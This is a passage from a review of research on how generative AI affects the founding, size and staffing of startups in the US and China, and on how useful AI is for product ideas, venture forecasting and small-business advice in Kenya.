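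The average cell had 4.8 registrations a quarter, but that average includes many rural cells with few or none. The high-AI cells lie mainly in large cities, so five more firms there is probably less than a doubling. Extreme values also strongly influence the estimate. One cell recorded 9,678 registrations in one quarter, which suggests that many companies there shared a registration address. When the researchers capped the most extreme 0.1 per cent of values, the estimate fell to 3.7 or 2.5 firms, depending on the method. An effect of 2.5 firms would amount to about 3 per cent of national registrations.

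Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Cofounder*, a later presentation of the same research, summarise the main checks:

| Check | Additional firms per cell and quarter |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 5.0 |
| Without Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong | 4.0 |
| Each high-AI cell against the five nearest cells without AI patents | 4.3 |
| Cells with unusually many non-AI patents | 0.2, not significant |
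| Cells with unusually many new firms in the past | 0.8 |
| AI label assigned to cells at random, average of 100 trials | 0.1 |

The last three rows are placebo tests, which apply the same method to labels that should not matter. If AI skills are the cause, these estimates should be close to zero. The random labels show that the method does not produce an effect by itself, but they cannot show that AI patents matter more than other features of the same neighbourhoods.

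The placebo test with non-AI patents is more useful for ruling out general inventiveness, but Hui Chen of MIT, in a January 2026 discussion of *AI as "Co-founder"*, argued that it should be as selective as the AI-patent measure. That measure selects 6 per cent of all cells, which may simply be the country's main innovation hubs. The placebo selects the top quarter of a smaller group of about 34,000 cells, many of which may be less remarkable places.

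The test with past entry is less reassuring than its small estimate suggests. The estimate is 0.8, compared with 5.0 in the main result, but it applies to about half of all cells instead of 6 per cent. Multiplied by some 82,000 cells, it amounts to about 64,000 additional firms a quarter, compared with 51,000 in the main estimate. Places that already had many new firms, for reasons unrelated to AI patents, therefore also gained more new firms than other places after 2022.

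This could happen even if AI had no effect, because the study compares numbers of firms, not percentages. Suppose a business district has 100 registrations a quarter and a suburb has 2, and both grow by 5 per cent. The district gains 5 firms and the suburb gains 0.1. If only the district has an AI patent, the method attributes the difference of 4.9 firms to AI. Cai and colleagues addressed this by matching cells within each city that had similar numbers of firms before ChatGPT. They report that the pattern persisted, especially for small firms, but they don't report its size, which would be useful because this is the most serious objection to the study.

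### Reopening, restricted access and the new company law

China dropped most of its pandemic restrictions in December 2022, about a week after ChatGPT's release. Comparing cells within a city removes the recovery common to the whole city, but shops and restaurants probably recovered more in busy centres than on the outskirts. The industry results partly fit a recovery from the pandemic. Retail had the largest increase, at 1.6 firms per cell, and catering and entertainment also grew, while software showed no detectable effect. But business services and technology services grew too, and together they account for more than a third of the total increase. A language model rated how much AI could help founders in each line of business, and the whole increase came from those with positive ratings. The evidence is therefore compatible with both the reopening and generative AI as causes.

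ChatGPT is less likely to have had an immediate effect because OpenAI did not offer it in mainland China. *AI as "Co-founder"* points out that developers and professionals soon reached it through foreign accounts and other indirect routes, and that Chinese companies launched substitutes from early 2023. But someone opening a shop was unlikely to use such indirect routes. The effect should therefore have been small at first and larger from about the second half of 2023, once the general public could use Chinese systems.

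The restrictions could also explain why local AI skills mattered so much. People who worked near AI specialists were more likely to know how to get access and how to use it. In a country where anyone could sign up, the difference between neighbourhoods might have been smaller even if the total effect was larger. The Chinese estimate is therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect elsewhere.

A change in Chinese company law affects which firms count as small in the study. A firm is small if its registered capital, the amount its owners promise to put in, is below 1 million yuan. From 2014, most founders could promise almost any amount without a fixed date for paying it. A revised law, adopted in December 2023 and in effect since July 2024, requires the owners of most new companies to pay within five years. A cautious founder who would once have promised 2 million yuan might now promise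 500,000, and the same business would count as small instead of large.

Such a change would be nationwide, but in a comparison of firm counts it would look largest in the cells with the most registrations. It would produce the pattern the study reports, with more small firms and fewer large ones. It cannot explain how the pattern began, because registrations had already shifted towards small firms in 2023, before the law was final. But it could have enlarged the estimates for 2024, especially after July. Repeating the analysis with data only up to mid-2023 would help show how much of the shift is due to the law. The estimate of five additional firms in total is more reliable, since moving a firm between categories does not change the total.

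### The estimates side by side

| Study | Groups compared | New firms measured by | Data end | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bena and colleagues, sectors | About 20 sectors, above and below the median use of Claude | Business applications | April 2025 | 3.8% more |
| Bena and colleagues, industries | 286 industries, above and below the median | Firms in a commercial directory | 2024 | Over 20% more in a typical industry |
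| Gallacher | 19 sectors, by an index of AI exposure | Business applications | March 2026 | 15 percentage points more growth per index point |
| Gupta and colleagues | 8,665 industry-state markets, above and below the median | Startups in investors' databases | February 2025 | 6% more |
| *AI as "Co-founder"* | 166,156 map cells, with and without AI patents | Company registrations | December 2024 | 5 more per cell and quarter, or 6.0% of national registrations |

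Gallacher's result looks much larger than the others partly because it describes the change up to a single late month, while the other estimates are averages that include the weak early period. Splitting the sectors by exposure into two groups of nine, leaving out retail in the middle, puts Gallacher's figures in a similar form. By March 2026, applications had grown by an average of 27 per cent in the more exposed group and 2 per cent in the less exposed group, a gap of 25 percentage points.

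The three US studies are less independent than they appear, because their exposure measures probably rank industries in much the same way. Anything other than generative AI that favoured office-based industries after 2022 would bias all three. The Chinese study has different weaknesses, so its agreement with them is stronger evidence than another comparison of US industries would be. Together, the results make it more likely than not that generative AI led to some additional firms being founded, mainly in services, but they do not establish how many.

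### Few sectors, remote work and the technology cycle

A comparison of 19 sectors can depend heavily on one or two. In Gallacher's data, applications for firms that manage other companies rose by 95 per cent, but only from 3,200 to 6,300 a month. Without this tiny sector, the gap between the more and less exposed halves shrinks from 25 to 17 percentage points. Finance is the most exposed sector, yet its applications grew by 6.7 per cent, slightly less than construction's. Professional services account for 24,000 of the 41,000 additional monthly applications in the more exposed half. Much of the evidence from broad sectors is therefore about consultants, designers, programmers and similar professionals.

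Using more industries does not solve the problem of remote work. Most jobs that AI can help with are done at a computer, and most of those can be done at home. Across Gallacher's 19 sectors, AI exposure and the share of jobs that people can do remotely have a correlation of 0.91, which makes it almost impossible to separate their effects. Gallacher also compared 82 narrower industries:

| Factors included | Effect of one point of AI exposure | Effect of moving from no remote jobs to all remote jobs |
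|---|---|---|
| AI exposure only | +15.8 percentage points | – |
| Remote work only | – | +76.2 percentage points |
| Both | −7.4 percentage points, not significant | +103.0 percentage points |

Once remote work is controlled for, AI exposure no longer predicts faster growth. Gallacher replies that the ability to work remotely is almost a by-product of the features that make a job suitable for AI, so controlling for it removes part of the effect under study. That is reasonable, but remote work can also encourage people to start firms by itself. An accountant, for example, could set up a practice at home in 2021 without generative AI. Timing is the better argument for AI, because remote work had spread years before the effect returned in 2024.

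The technology industry's own business cycle could also bias estimates of AI's effect. Higher interest rates and layoffs in 2022 and 2023 discouraged some people from founding firms in exposed industries but pushed others into self-employment, so the direction of the bias is uncertain. Excitement about AI could also have attracted investors and founders before the tools saved them any work. The resulting firms would exist because of AI in a broad sense, but not because it had lowered costs.

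### From relative effects to a national total

In October 2022, the nine more exposed sectors in Gallacher's data received about 149,000 of the 419,000 US applications. By a rough calculation, an effect of 3.8 per cent would add about 5,700 applications a month, or just over 1 per cent of the US total. If AI caused all of the faster growth in these sectors up to March 2026, the addition would be about 33,000 a month, or 8 per cent.

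Both figures assume that AI neither helped founders in the less exposed sectors nor drew them away to the more exposed ones.

The Chinese figure of 6.0 per cent depends on the same assumption. If generative AI also added one new firm a year to every cell in the country, the total would rise from 51,000 additional firms a quarter to about 93,000. But founders can easily choose an address a few kilometres away. If the additional firms would otherwise have registered elsewhere in the same city, the national increase would be zero. Comparing neighbouring areas removes many differences between cities, but it makes such relocation harder to detect.

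### Data from before current AI agents

Only Gallacher's data extend beyond April 2025, so the other studies exclude most of the second rise in US business applications, which began early that year. Those studies mostly describe founders who used chatbots and early coding assistants and had to assemble and check much of the work themselves. By late 2026, AI agents could often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If the effect depends on how much work AI can do, the earlier estimates are probably too low for today's founders.

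Bena and colleagues divided the queries to Claude by how people worked with it, and repeated their analysis for each type of use. The number of new firms increased in industries where people gave Claude a task to complete, and also where they used it to learn, check their work or improve a draft step by step. They found no significant effect for work in which Claude responded mainly to feedback from its environment, such as error messages from a program. They suggest that this kind of use was still too advanced for the period. Coding agents now work largely in this way.

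## Smaller teams and the work of early employees

Founders usually make their first hire because they have more work than they can do themselves, or because some of it needs a skill they lack. Generative AI can help in both cases. It may make a hire unnecessary even if it can do only part of the job, as long as the founder can manage the rest. The made-up figures below are weekly hours at a small software firm.

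| Work | Founder and one employee | Founder with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 30 | 10 |
| Customer enquiries | 20 | 6 |
| Bookkeeping and administration | 10 | 4 |
| Sales calls and meetings | 20 | 20 |
| Coordinating with the employee | 5 | 0 |
| Checking the AI's work | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 50 |

A founder who can work 50 hours a week needs help in the first case but not in the second. She would exceed that limit again if checking took 16 hours instead of 10. If the number of customers doubled, sales alone might take 40 hours. AI may therefore only postpone the first hire, who may be a salesperson instead of a programmer.

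A co-founder is harder to replace with AI than an early employee. A founder who cannot program can use AI to do much of a technical co-founder's work and keep the shares she would have given away. But a co-founder may also invest money, bring contacts and refuse to go along with a bad idea. AI can point out flaws in a plan, but it loses nothing if the firm fails. Customers and investors may hesitate to rely on a firm that would stop working if one person fell ill.

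### What founders hand over to AI

Bena and colleagues searched company blogs, job advertisements and interviews for evidence of how startups use generative AI internally. The most common uses were in engineering, marketing and operations, followed by product design, sales and customer service. At one startup, technicians use ChatGPT to help troubleshoot and answer customers' questions. Public sources probably overstate engineering's share of use, because firms write about their programming tools to attract programmers and have less reason to publicise how they handle complaints.

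For *Delegating to AI*, a June 2026 working paper, Innessa Colaiacovo and Rembrand Koning surveyed 199 founders of North American technology startups. According to a summary by the writer Antoine Buteau, founders who used AI estimated that without it they would need 55 per cent more employees on average to produce the same output. The median estimate was 17 per cent, and about 30 per cent of founders said they would need no extra employees. For a firm with 16 employees, the sample's average, the mean estimate corresponds to about nine more people and the median to about three.

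Founders who had deliberately built AI into their firm's workflows estimated that they would need 91 per cent more employees without it, compared with 24 per cent more at firms where staff used AI informally. Reorganising work may produce the larger savings, but firms with the most to gain may also be the most willing to reorganise. Founders cannot observe their own firm without AI, and they may be inclined to think well of the technology because two-thirds of those surveyed sold a product with a generative AI component.

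Colaiacovo and Koning also asked founders how likely they would be to choose each of three arrangements for customer service. The average answers were 74 per cent for a person working with AI, 42 per cent for a person alone and 39 per cent for AI alone. Founders rated each arrangement separately, so the figures do not add up to 100.

The researchers then showed each founder either optimistic or pessimistic information, chosen at random, about AI's performance in customer service. Founders who saw the optimistic version rated AI's ability about 5 percentage points higher than those who saw the pessimistic one, and their willingness to use AI alone was about 4 points higher. But founders who agreed about AI's ability still differed widely in their willingness to use it. Buteau suggests that some worry about damage to their brand, recovering from errors or losing sight of what happens in their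 own firm. A founder remains responsible for a wrong refund or a rude reply, even if AI makes such mistakes no more often than an employee would.

### Job cuts at existing startups

Gupta and colleagues examined whether startups employed fewer people, using the LinkedIn career histories of staff at 94,789 US startups founded between 2018 and 2021. The startups had about 11 employees on average. The researchers estimated what share of each startup's tasks generative AI could do, based on its staff in the autumn of 2022, and tracked employment from July 2021 to August 2025. Their main comparison adjusts for changes that affected a whole industry or state in a given quarter.

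After the release of ChatGPT, employment at a startup with 100 per cent exposure to AI fell by about 8 per cent relative to one with no exposure. *Generative AI is changing how startups scale*, an article from UNC Kenan-Flagler, the business school where three of the researchers work, describes this as the fall at the startups "most exposed" to AI. But hardly any startup comes close to full exposure. The average was 31 per cent, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

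At average exposure, the estimate implies that employment fell by 2.4 per cent, or about one job for every four startups of average size. The paper reports a fall of 3.1 per cent for the median startup, but that calculation uses a median exposure of 40.5 per cent, while the paper's summary statistics put the median at 31 per cent.

The decline appeared within two quarters, lasted until the data ended, and was also present outside the technology sector. Unlike Gallacher's estimate for business applications, it remained when the researchers controlled for remote work. When they also controlled for offshoring and technology jobs, it shrank only to about 6 per cent at full exposure. The fall in employment is better established than its cause in any particular firm, since LinkedIn does not record whether a manager dismissed someone because of AI.

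Startups cut jobs mainly through departures. Hiring hardly changed, but the departure rate rose by 25 per cent at full exposure, or by about 8 per cent at average exposure. The losses were concentrated among junior staff and people who carried out work rather than managed it. Senior employees made up about 57 per cent of staff, and their share rose by only roughly half a percentage point at average exposure. Most startups still had junior employees.

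The researchers' distinction between core and supplemental tasks helps explain who left. Writing code is a core task for a junior programmer, while a sales manager may write reports only to support other work. At full exposure, employment fell by about 14 per cent where AI could do only core tasks, but rose by about 19 per cent where it could do only supplemental ones. AI seems to replace people when it can do the main part of their job, and to make them more useful when it can do only the supporting tasks.

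Gupta and colleagues also followed the people who left. About 44 per cent of the additional departures led to a gap of at least six months before the next job, and about 20 per cent to a gap of at least a year. Moves to jobs that were less exposed to AI or paid less increased, while moves to better-paid jobs did not. This suggests that many did not leave by choice. But a gap on LinkedIn may also mean study, freelance work or an outdated profile, and the salaries are predicted from factors such as role, seniority, employer and location.

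Employment fell much more at startups whose founders had technical skills. At full exposure, it fell by about 19 per cent if a founder had a computer science degree and 14 per cent if a founder had worked as a programmer, compared with 3 to 5 per cent among other startups. At average exposure, the 19 per cent fall would be about 6 per cent. Whether founders had started a firm before or had venture capital made no clear difference. Founders who can code may need fewer programmers because they can check what an AI system has written. They may also have tried the new tools earlier.

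### More code from fewer people

A startup that loses staff may just be shrinking, so Gupta and colleagues also looked at output. They counted contributions to the startups' projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. At full exposure, total contributions rose by 64 per cent and contributions per employee rose by 75 per cent. At the average exposure, the total would have risen by between 17 and 20 per cent.

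Only 20 per cent of the startups could be matched to GitHub, and they are probably more focused on software than the rest. Contributions are also a poor measure of value once AI can write code, because a programmer can produce twice as much code without making the product better. AI may even write code that someone later has to repair.

Sales are a better test. More exposed startups became more likely to rank in the top fifth by sales and by sales per employee, by about 25 and 20 per cent respectively at full exposure. The researchers could match 45 per cent of the startups to sales data, and they acknowledge that each measure is noisy. Still, sales would not normally rise at firms that were cutting staff because business was bad, so the combination of smaller teams and higher sales supports the view that AI helped the remaining employees do more.

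### How much smaller new firms are

Founders who started firms after ChatGPT appeared could plan for small teams, whereas startups that already had staff had to reduce theirs. Bena and colleagues compared startups in the Crunchbase database at the end of their founding year. After 2022, new startups in industries more exposed to generative AI had nearly 25 per cent fewer employees relative to those in less exposed industries. The average startup had 4.6 employees, so the difference is slightly more than one person.

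One-person startups became much more common in the exposed industries. Startups with more than ten employees became more common in the less exposed ones, which also widened the gap, so the 25 per cent gap does not mean that exposed startups shrank by a quarter.

New startups also employed people in fewer different occupations. The share of software developers across the startups rose from 6.6 to 11.3 per cent, while the shares of chief executives, marketing managers and general operations managers fell. This seems at odds with the job cuts at existing startups, where managers were less likely to lose their jobs than people who carried out the work. One possible reason is that more of the new startups sold AI products, which need developers. Another is that founders of two-person firms may write code themselves and list their job as engineer on LinkedIn.

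In China, new companies changed far less. *AI as "Co-founder"* reports that after ChatGPT's release, the average number of shareholders per new firm fell by 0.021 in areas with AI patents, relative to other areas in the same city. This was a fall of 1.4 per cent from an average of about 1.5. The average number of executives fell by 0.016 from about two, and only small firms showed a clear decline.

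These results are statistically significant, but they do not show that AI commonly replaces a co-founder. The number of executives also had little room to fall, because until July 2024 Chinese law required even a small company to have a director and a separate supervisor, which normally meant at least two people. The revised law lets small companies do without a supervisor if all shareholders agree, which could account for some of the decline. The registrations do not record the number of employees.

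Repeat founders also started smaller firms. Among small new firms in areas with AI patents, the share with more registered capital than the founder's previous firm fell by 5.4 percentage points relative to other areas. The paper also concludes that these founders' new firms were "about seven times smaller" than their previous ones, but its estimate doesn't show that. The average ratio of new to old capital fell by 7.1, which could mean a fall from 10 to 2.9, and a few founders with very small previous firms can greatly raise such an average. The revised law also gave founders a reason to register less capital.

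### How AI-native firms are organised

*AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) compared AI-native startups with others from the same industry and period. Among firms that attended the accelerator Y Combinator between 2020 and 2024, the AI-native ones were 25 per cent smaller. In a broader sample of US firms with venture capital, they were 12 per cent smaller, according to HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*

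The AI-native firms had a 13 per cent higher share of engineers. Their shares of managers and entry-level workers were each about 15 per cent lower, and they averaged half a level less hierarchy. Investors valued them about as highly as the larger startups. But these valuations may reflect enthusiasm for AI and do not prove that each employee produces more.

Kim and Koning distinguish two ways in which AI could keep a team small. In the process channel, employees use AI to do their work. In the product channel, the firm builds AI into what it sells, so customers can get the work done without the firm's staff. Buteau, in *The Rise of the AI Native Firm*, gives the example of Gamma, which has a team of about 30 people and makes presentation software used by millions. If a design agency gave its staff the same technology, they would still have to discuss each presentation with the client and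 revise it. Gamma's customers do some of this work themselves when they write the instructions and check the slides.

The evidence favours the product channel. AI-native firms that provide services were about 70 per cent smaller than comparable service firms. AI startups were 2.6 times as likely as other startups to mention tools such as ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot in job advertisements, but startups that mentioned them did not have smaller teams.

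Job advertisements are a weak test of the process channel, though, because a startup that uses AI instead of hiring doesn't post any. An advertisement that mentions a tool also shows only that employees may use it, whereas Colaiacovo and Koning found large reported savings mainly where founders had reorganised the work. Nor can the comparison show what would have happened to the same firm without AI, since engineers who prefer small teams may be more likely to found AI companies.

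### Why estimates of total employment differ

If more firms are founded but each employs fewer people, total employment could rise or fall. Bena and colleagues found that in exposed industries, employment at firms up to about a year old rose by 7.4 per cent relative to less exposed ones, and average monthly earnings at these firms rose by about 5 per cent. Neither changed significantly at older firms. Average earnings may have risen because the new firms hired more developers and fewer junior staff, without anyone being paid more for the same job.

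The study's three estimates describe different firms. The 20 per cent rise in the number of firms comes from a commercial directory, the 25 per cent fall in employees per firm from startups in Crunchbase, and the 7.4 per cent from official data on employers of all kinds, including ordinary restaurants and accountants. Together, the first two would imply 10 per cent fewer employees in total (1.20 × 0.75 = 0.90), but the official data are the best guide to jobs. They also suggest that the size of the typical new employer fell by much less than that of the typical Crunchbase startup, if it fell at all.

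Gupta and colleagues found a similar gain at new startups, where employment rose by about 5 per cent in markets with above-median exposure. When they included startups that already existed, many of which had cut staff, total startup employment fell by 0.5 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. A made-up market shows how both studies can be right.

| Group | Jobs without AI | Jobs with AI | Change |
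|---|---|---|---|
| New startups | 1,000 | 1,050 | +5.0% |
| Existing startups | 4,000 | 3,925 | −1.9% |
| All startups | 5,000 | 4,975 | −0.5% |
| Long-established firms | 95,000 | 95,000 | 0% |
| All firms except new startups | 99,000 | 98,925 | −0.1% |

If a researcher compares new firms with all others, the new firms show a clear gain and the others show almost no change, because long-established firms employ so many people that the cuts at existing startups barely affect the total. In a study of startups alone, the gain and the cuts cancel out. The real studies also define markets differently, since only Gupta and colleagues divide industries by state.

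Both results are relative, so neither measures the change in employment across the whole economy. Some people can also lose work even if total employment is stable. A junior analyst who loses her job at a four-year-old startup may not have the skills for a job at a new one, particularly if it is hiring an experienced developer.

### The one-person billion-dollar company

In early 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that AI would make possible a "one-person billion-dollar company", according to Forrester's *Beware The Magical Two-Person, $1 Billion AI-Driven Startup*. The best-known candidate is Medvi, a Los Angeles company that sells weight-loss drugs online. The trade publication Drug Discovery and Development says that The New York Times profiled Medvi in April 2026 as an example of Altman's vision, with two full-time employees, the founder Matthew Gallagher and his brother,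 and projected sales of $1.8 billion that year. Moneywise reports that Altman told the newspaper he had won a bet with other technology executives about when such a company would appear.

Medvi does not fit the prediction, even if the sales forecast was accurate. It had two employees, and a company's annual sales are not the same as its value. A firm that sells other companies' drugs has to pay for the drugs, the medical services and the advertising, so it may keep only a small part of its sales as profit. Mediaweek's *AI could make MEDVi $1b in sales* puts Medvi's 2025 sales at $401 million and notes that outside partners filled the gaps in its operations. Without those partners' employees, Medvi would need a much larger payroll.

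The company also received a warning letter from the US Food and Drug Administration and faced a class action lawsuit and allegations that it used misleading advertisements and deepfake images. Mediaweek reported that some of the doctors on the company's website did not exist or did not know that it was using their identities. If false advertising contributed to the company's sales, those sales are not good evidence of what two people can do with AI.

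Smaller successes are much easier to find. International Business Times' *The Next Million-Dollar Company Could Have Just One Employee* (2026) describes founders who use AI agents to answer sales emails and monitor finances. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *AI把创业门槛降到最低* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, the payments company Stripe counts thousands of one-person businesses with revenue above $1 million on its platform. Their number doubled between 2023 and 2025, and the number with revenue above $10 million tripled. Some of this growth may come from Stripe gaining customers, and a business without employees may still pay freelancers.

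The same report describes Ben Broca, who founded a company in December 2025 that sells AI tools to entrepreneurs. Within months he had 10,000 paying customers and no employees, and he expected $10 million in revenue for 2026. AI answers his email, helps him write code and handles refunds. But he lost money on many customers because he paid for every request that Anthropic's Claude handled, so he switched to free Chinese models. He has also raised $30 million from investors. Troy Johnston, who runs a credit card app by himself in Florida, makes about $3,000 a month in profit.

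## AI as a source of business advice and know-how

A founder without employees may have no one to tell her that her idea is poor or her prices are too low. She can ask a language model to suggest products, compare business ideas, or advise her on running an existing firm. Some of these uses require more judgement from her than others. She can easily discard the bad ideas from a list of a hundred products, but she loses money if she follows bad advice on prices.

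### Product ideas from students and from GPT-4

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared product ideas from MBA students with ideas from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The students took a course in 2021, before such tools were common, in which they had to propose a physical product for college students that could sell for $50 or less. GPT-4 produced 100 ideas from the same instructions, and another 100 after the researchers added six successful ideas from earlier classes. About 20 college-age Americans rated how likely they would be to buy each product, and a separate panel rated novelty.

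| | Students | GPT-4, instructions only | GPT-4, with six examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Average purchase intent | 40.4% | 46.4% | 49.3% |
| Ideas among the best 40 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Average novelty | 40.6% | 36.7% | 36.1% |
| Average similarity to the group's other ideas | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.43 |

GPT-4's ideas were seven times as likely as students' ideas to rank in the top tenth. Purchase intent hardly changed when GPT-4 reworded the students' ideas in its own style, so better writing does not explain the gap. But the raters spent no money, and an average rating favours products that many people mildly like over products that a few people badly want, even though those few customers can often sustain a new firm.

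The similarity figures measure how close the descriptions are in meaning, and in practice run from about 0 for unrelated ideas to 1 for identical ones. GPT-4's ideas were much more alike than the students'. Terwiesch and colleagues found the same pattern in data from three earlier studies, though the size of the difference varied greatly.

This sameness matters little to a single founder. If ratings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 100 independent ideas will be about 25 points above the average, and the best of 50 about 22. So if half of the AI's ideas only repeat the others, her best idea will be rated about 3 points lower, which is less than the 6 to 9 points by which GPT-4's average exceeded the students'.

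Ideas may lose more diversity when many founders consult the same model. When the researchers started a new session for every idea, much as a thousand founders working separately would, the ideas became far less diverse. Markets have room for fewer firms when products are more similar, as in Salop's model, so this loss of diversity could prevent some of the additional entry that AI makes possible.

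Combining ideas from four companies' models produced a pool about as diverse as the students'. Giving the model a random persona or constraint, such as a product that folds flat enough for an envelope, also increased variety, as did letting people choose the problem and asking AI only for the solution. Several later models produced more varied ideas than the original GPT-4, but OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, produced less varied ones and repeatedly suggested desk organisers. None of the models tested is newer than early 2025.

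It is unclear how much is lost when AI leaves parts of the market unexplored. The further a student's idea was from the nearest AI idea, the less people wanted to buy it, so much of what AI missed seems to have had little appeal. However, students and GPT-4 produced equal numbers of ideas that scored above the median on both novelty and purchase intent.

### Forecasting which ventures will raise money

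Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, tested whether language models can help founders choose among ideas. They used 30 US technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in autumn 2025. All the projects had launched after the models' training data ended, and none had finished raising money, so neither people nor models could look up the results.

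The researchers gave each model anonymous summaries of two projects at a time and had it analyse them and predict which would raise more money. They ran all 435 possible pairs twice, once in each order, and ranked the projects by number of wins. They then compared this ranking with the money each project raised.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation with the result | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
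| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best of three investors with MBA training | 0.45 | 67% |
| 346 managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst of the three investors | 0.04 | 52% |
| Guessing | 0 | 50% |

The advantage over the managers is large, but each manager compared only three pairs and was paid $7.50 plus a small chance of a bonus. The gap between Gemini and the best investor could be due to chance (p = 0.063). A founder also would not have known in advance to choose Gemini. Anthropic's Claude models ranked near the bottom here, even though they did well on most standard tests. Combining several models' forecasts did not beat the best single model, but it would save a founder from having to choose one.

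Money raised on Kickstarter is also an early and narrow measure of success. The venture capital partners in Kerr and colleagues' study had to judge how companies would fare over many years, and their first scores hardly predicted returns. Nobody has yet tested language models on live ventures over such a long period.

Still, using AI to compare ideas seems to require less of a founder's own judgement than running a business on AI advice does. The main risk is that she will probably describe her favourite idea too generously, whereas in the experiment GPT-5 wrote all the summaries in a standard format. A ranking also doesn't show whether the best idea on her list is worth leaving a job for.

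### Whether past data can reveal new opportunities

Some scholars doubt that a system trained on existing text can recognise a truly new opportunity. Teppo Felin and Todd Zenger argued in 2018 that innovative strategies depend more on original theories than on data. In *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), Felin and Matthias Holweg argue that a language model trained on everything written before 1900 would have learned that many attempts at powered flight had failed and that eminent scientists thought it impractical. The Wright brothers instead had a theory of which problems they needed to solve, including steering, and ran experiments to get the data they lacked.

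Csaszar and colleagues describe two related objections. The first is that with some business outcomes, unlike a dice throw, nobody knows the possible results or their probabilities, and the founder's own actions partly determine what happens. The second is that much business knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it through practice and never write it down. A shopkeeper may know which customers will pay their debts without being able to explain how.

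The first argument for AI advice is that human judgement is unreliable. People attend to a few striking facts and often give different answers to the same question on different days. A language model can combine many weak signals and draw on far more cases than any investor has seen. Csaszar and colleagues also note that AI systems have discovered physical laws and designed proteins. Training on past data therefore does not generally limit a system to old answers.

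The two sides may disagree more about how to find out whether ideas work than about where they come from. A laboratory can test a new protein, but a founder has to offer her product to strangers to learn whether they want it. If AI makes such trials cheaper, as the Chicago dissertation suggests, it helps founders produce new data whether or not it can predict the result. In that case, the Wright brothers' example supports running cheap experiments as much as it supports relying on human intuition.

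The Kickstarter results count against a broad claim that AI cannot judge uncertain ventures. They only partly address the argument made by Felin and his co-authors, because people had already conceived all 30 projects. A better test would measure whether models can identify ventures that most investors rejected but that later succeeded, though it would require a far larger sample. Even accurate forecasts might give a founder little advantage if her rivals could buy the same ones. Csaszar and colleagues expect the advantage to shift to firms with private data, unusual ways of framing a problem, and the ability to act quickly on a forecast.

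### An AI adviser for small businesses in Kenya

Advice on running a business is harder to evaluate than a list of ideas, because its value depends on facts the adviser may not know. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) tested AI advice in a field experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, recruited through Facebook advertisements in 2023. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. The businesses included farms, food stalls, clothing shops and internet cafés.

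The researchers randomly gave 322 owners free use of a WhatsApp assistant built on GPT-4. Its instructions described small businesses in Kenya, so that it would suggest borrowing from relatives or a savings group instead of seeking venture capital. It answered most questions with three to five practical suggestions, and owners could type a number to learn more about one. The other 318 owners received a business guide from the International Labour Organization as a placebo, since owners rarely use such guides. Only one person in the study later mentioned the guide.

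Owners reported their revenue and profits in three surveys before they received the assistant or guide and in four more over roughly the next two months. The researchers combined these figures into one index of performance. The assistant had no detectable average effect on this index. The estimate was 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16, so a modest average gain remains possible.

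The average combined opposite effects on two groups that the researchers had planned in advance to compare. The assistant raised revenue and profits by about 15 per cent among owners who had performed above the median before the experiment, but lowered them by about 8 per cent among those below it. The later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, puts the loss at nearly 10 per cent and says only that stronger performers "may have benefited". That caution is justified, because when Otis and colleagues adjust for the number of tests they ran, in the online appendix, the p-value is 0.02 for the loss but 0.09 for the gain. The harm to weaker performers is therefore better established than the benefit to stronger ones, although it is smaller.

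Few owners dropped out, and 97 per cent completed all the later surveys. The researchers give conflicting figures for how many owners already used AI. The appendix reports that 36 per cent used ChatGPT at least once a week before the experiment, but *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' article for MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that 80 per cent had never used a generative AI tool. If the appendix is correct, many owners in the comparison group could get AI advice too, and the experiment may understate both the gains and the losses.

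### Why the same assistant helped some owners and hurt others

Stronger performers might have asked better questions, received better answers, or made better use of the answers. Otis and colleagues compared these explanations using the text of 4,810 messages and every reply. Both groups sent similar numbers of messages on similar subjects. A machine-learning model did no better than guessing at telling stronger from weaker performers, whether it used their questions or the assistant's answers.

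Owners received about two dozen suggestions each, on average, far more than most could carry out. Stronger and weaker performers differed in what they did next. Among weaker performers without the assistant, 39 per cent mentioned discounts or advertising when they described changes to their business, and the share was 12 percentage points higher among those with it. Stronger performers more often described specific changes, such as renting out gaming accessories in an internet café or introducing a popular detergent at a car wash.

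A discount can do harm. Suppose a café owner sells 100 meals a day at 200 shillings, and each meal costs her 150 shillings to make, so her daily profit is 5,000 shillings. If she cuts the price by 10 per cent, she earns only 30 shillings per meal and must sell 167 meals to make the same profit. The cut might work beside a busy bus station where a rival charges 190, but it will fail if her customers come because hers is the only café in the street, which the assistant cannot take into account unless she mentions it.

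Otis and colleagues conclude that the owners' judgement made the difference. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because they sorted owners by past revenue and profit, not by judgement. Owners with higher profits also have more money, which they would need to buy gaming accessories to rent out but not to cut prices. Some of the advertising may also have brought in customers after the surveys ended. An experiment could separate these explanations by helping some owners choose among the suggestions and giving others a small grant to carry them out.

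David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that there is some evidence that human coaches can help fill the gap. Once built, the assistant costs only a few dollars per participant, so a programme that added some coaching might still be cheaper than conventional business training.

### Showing startups where to use AI

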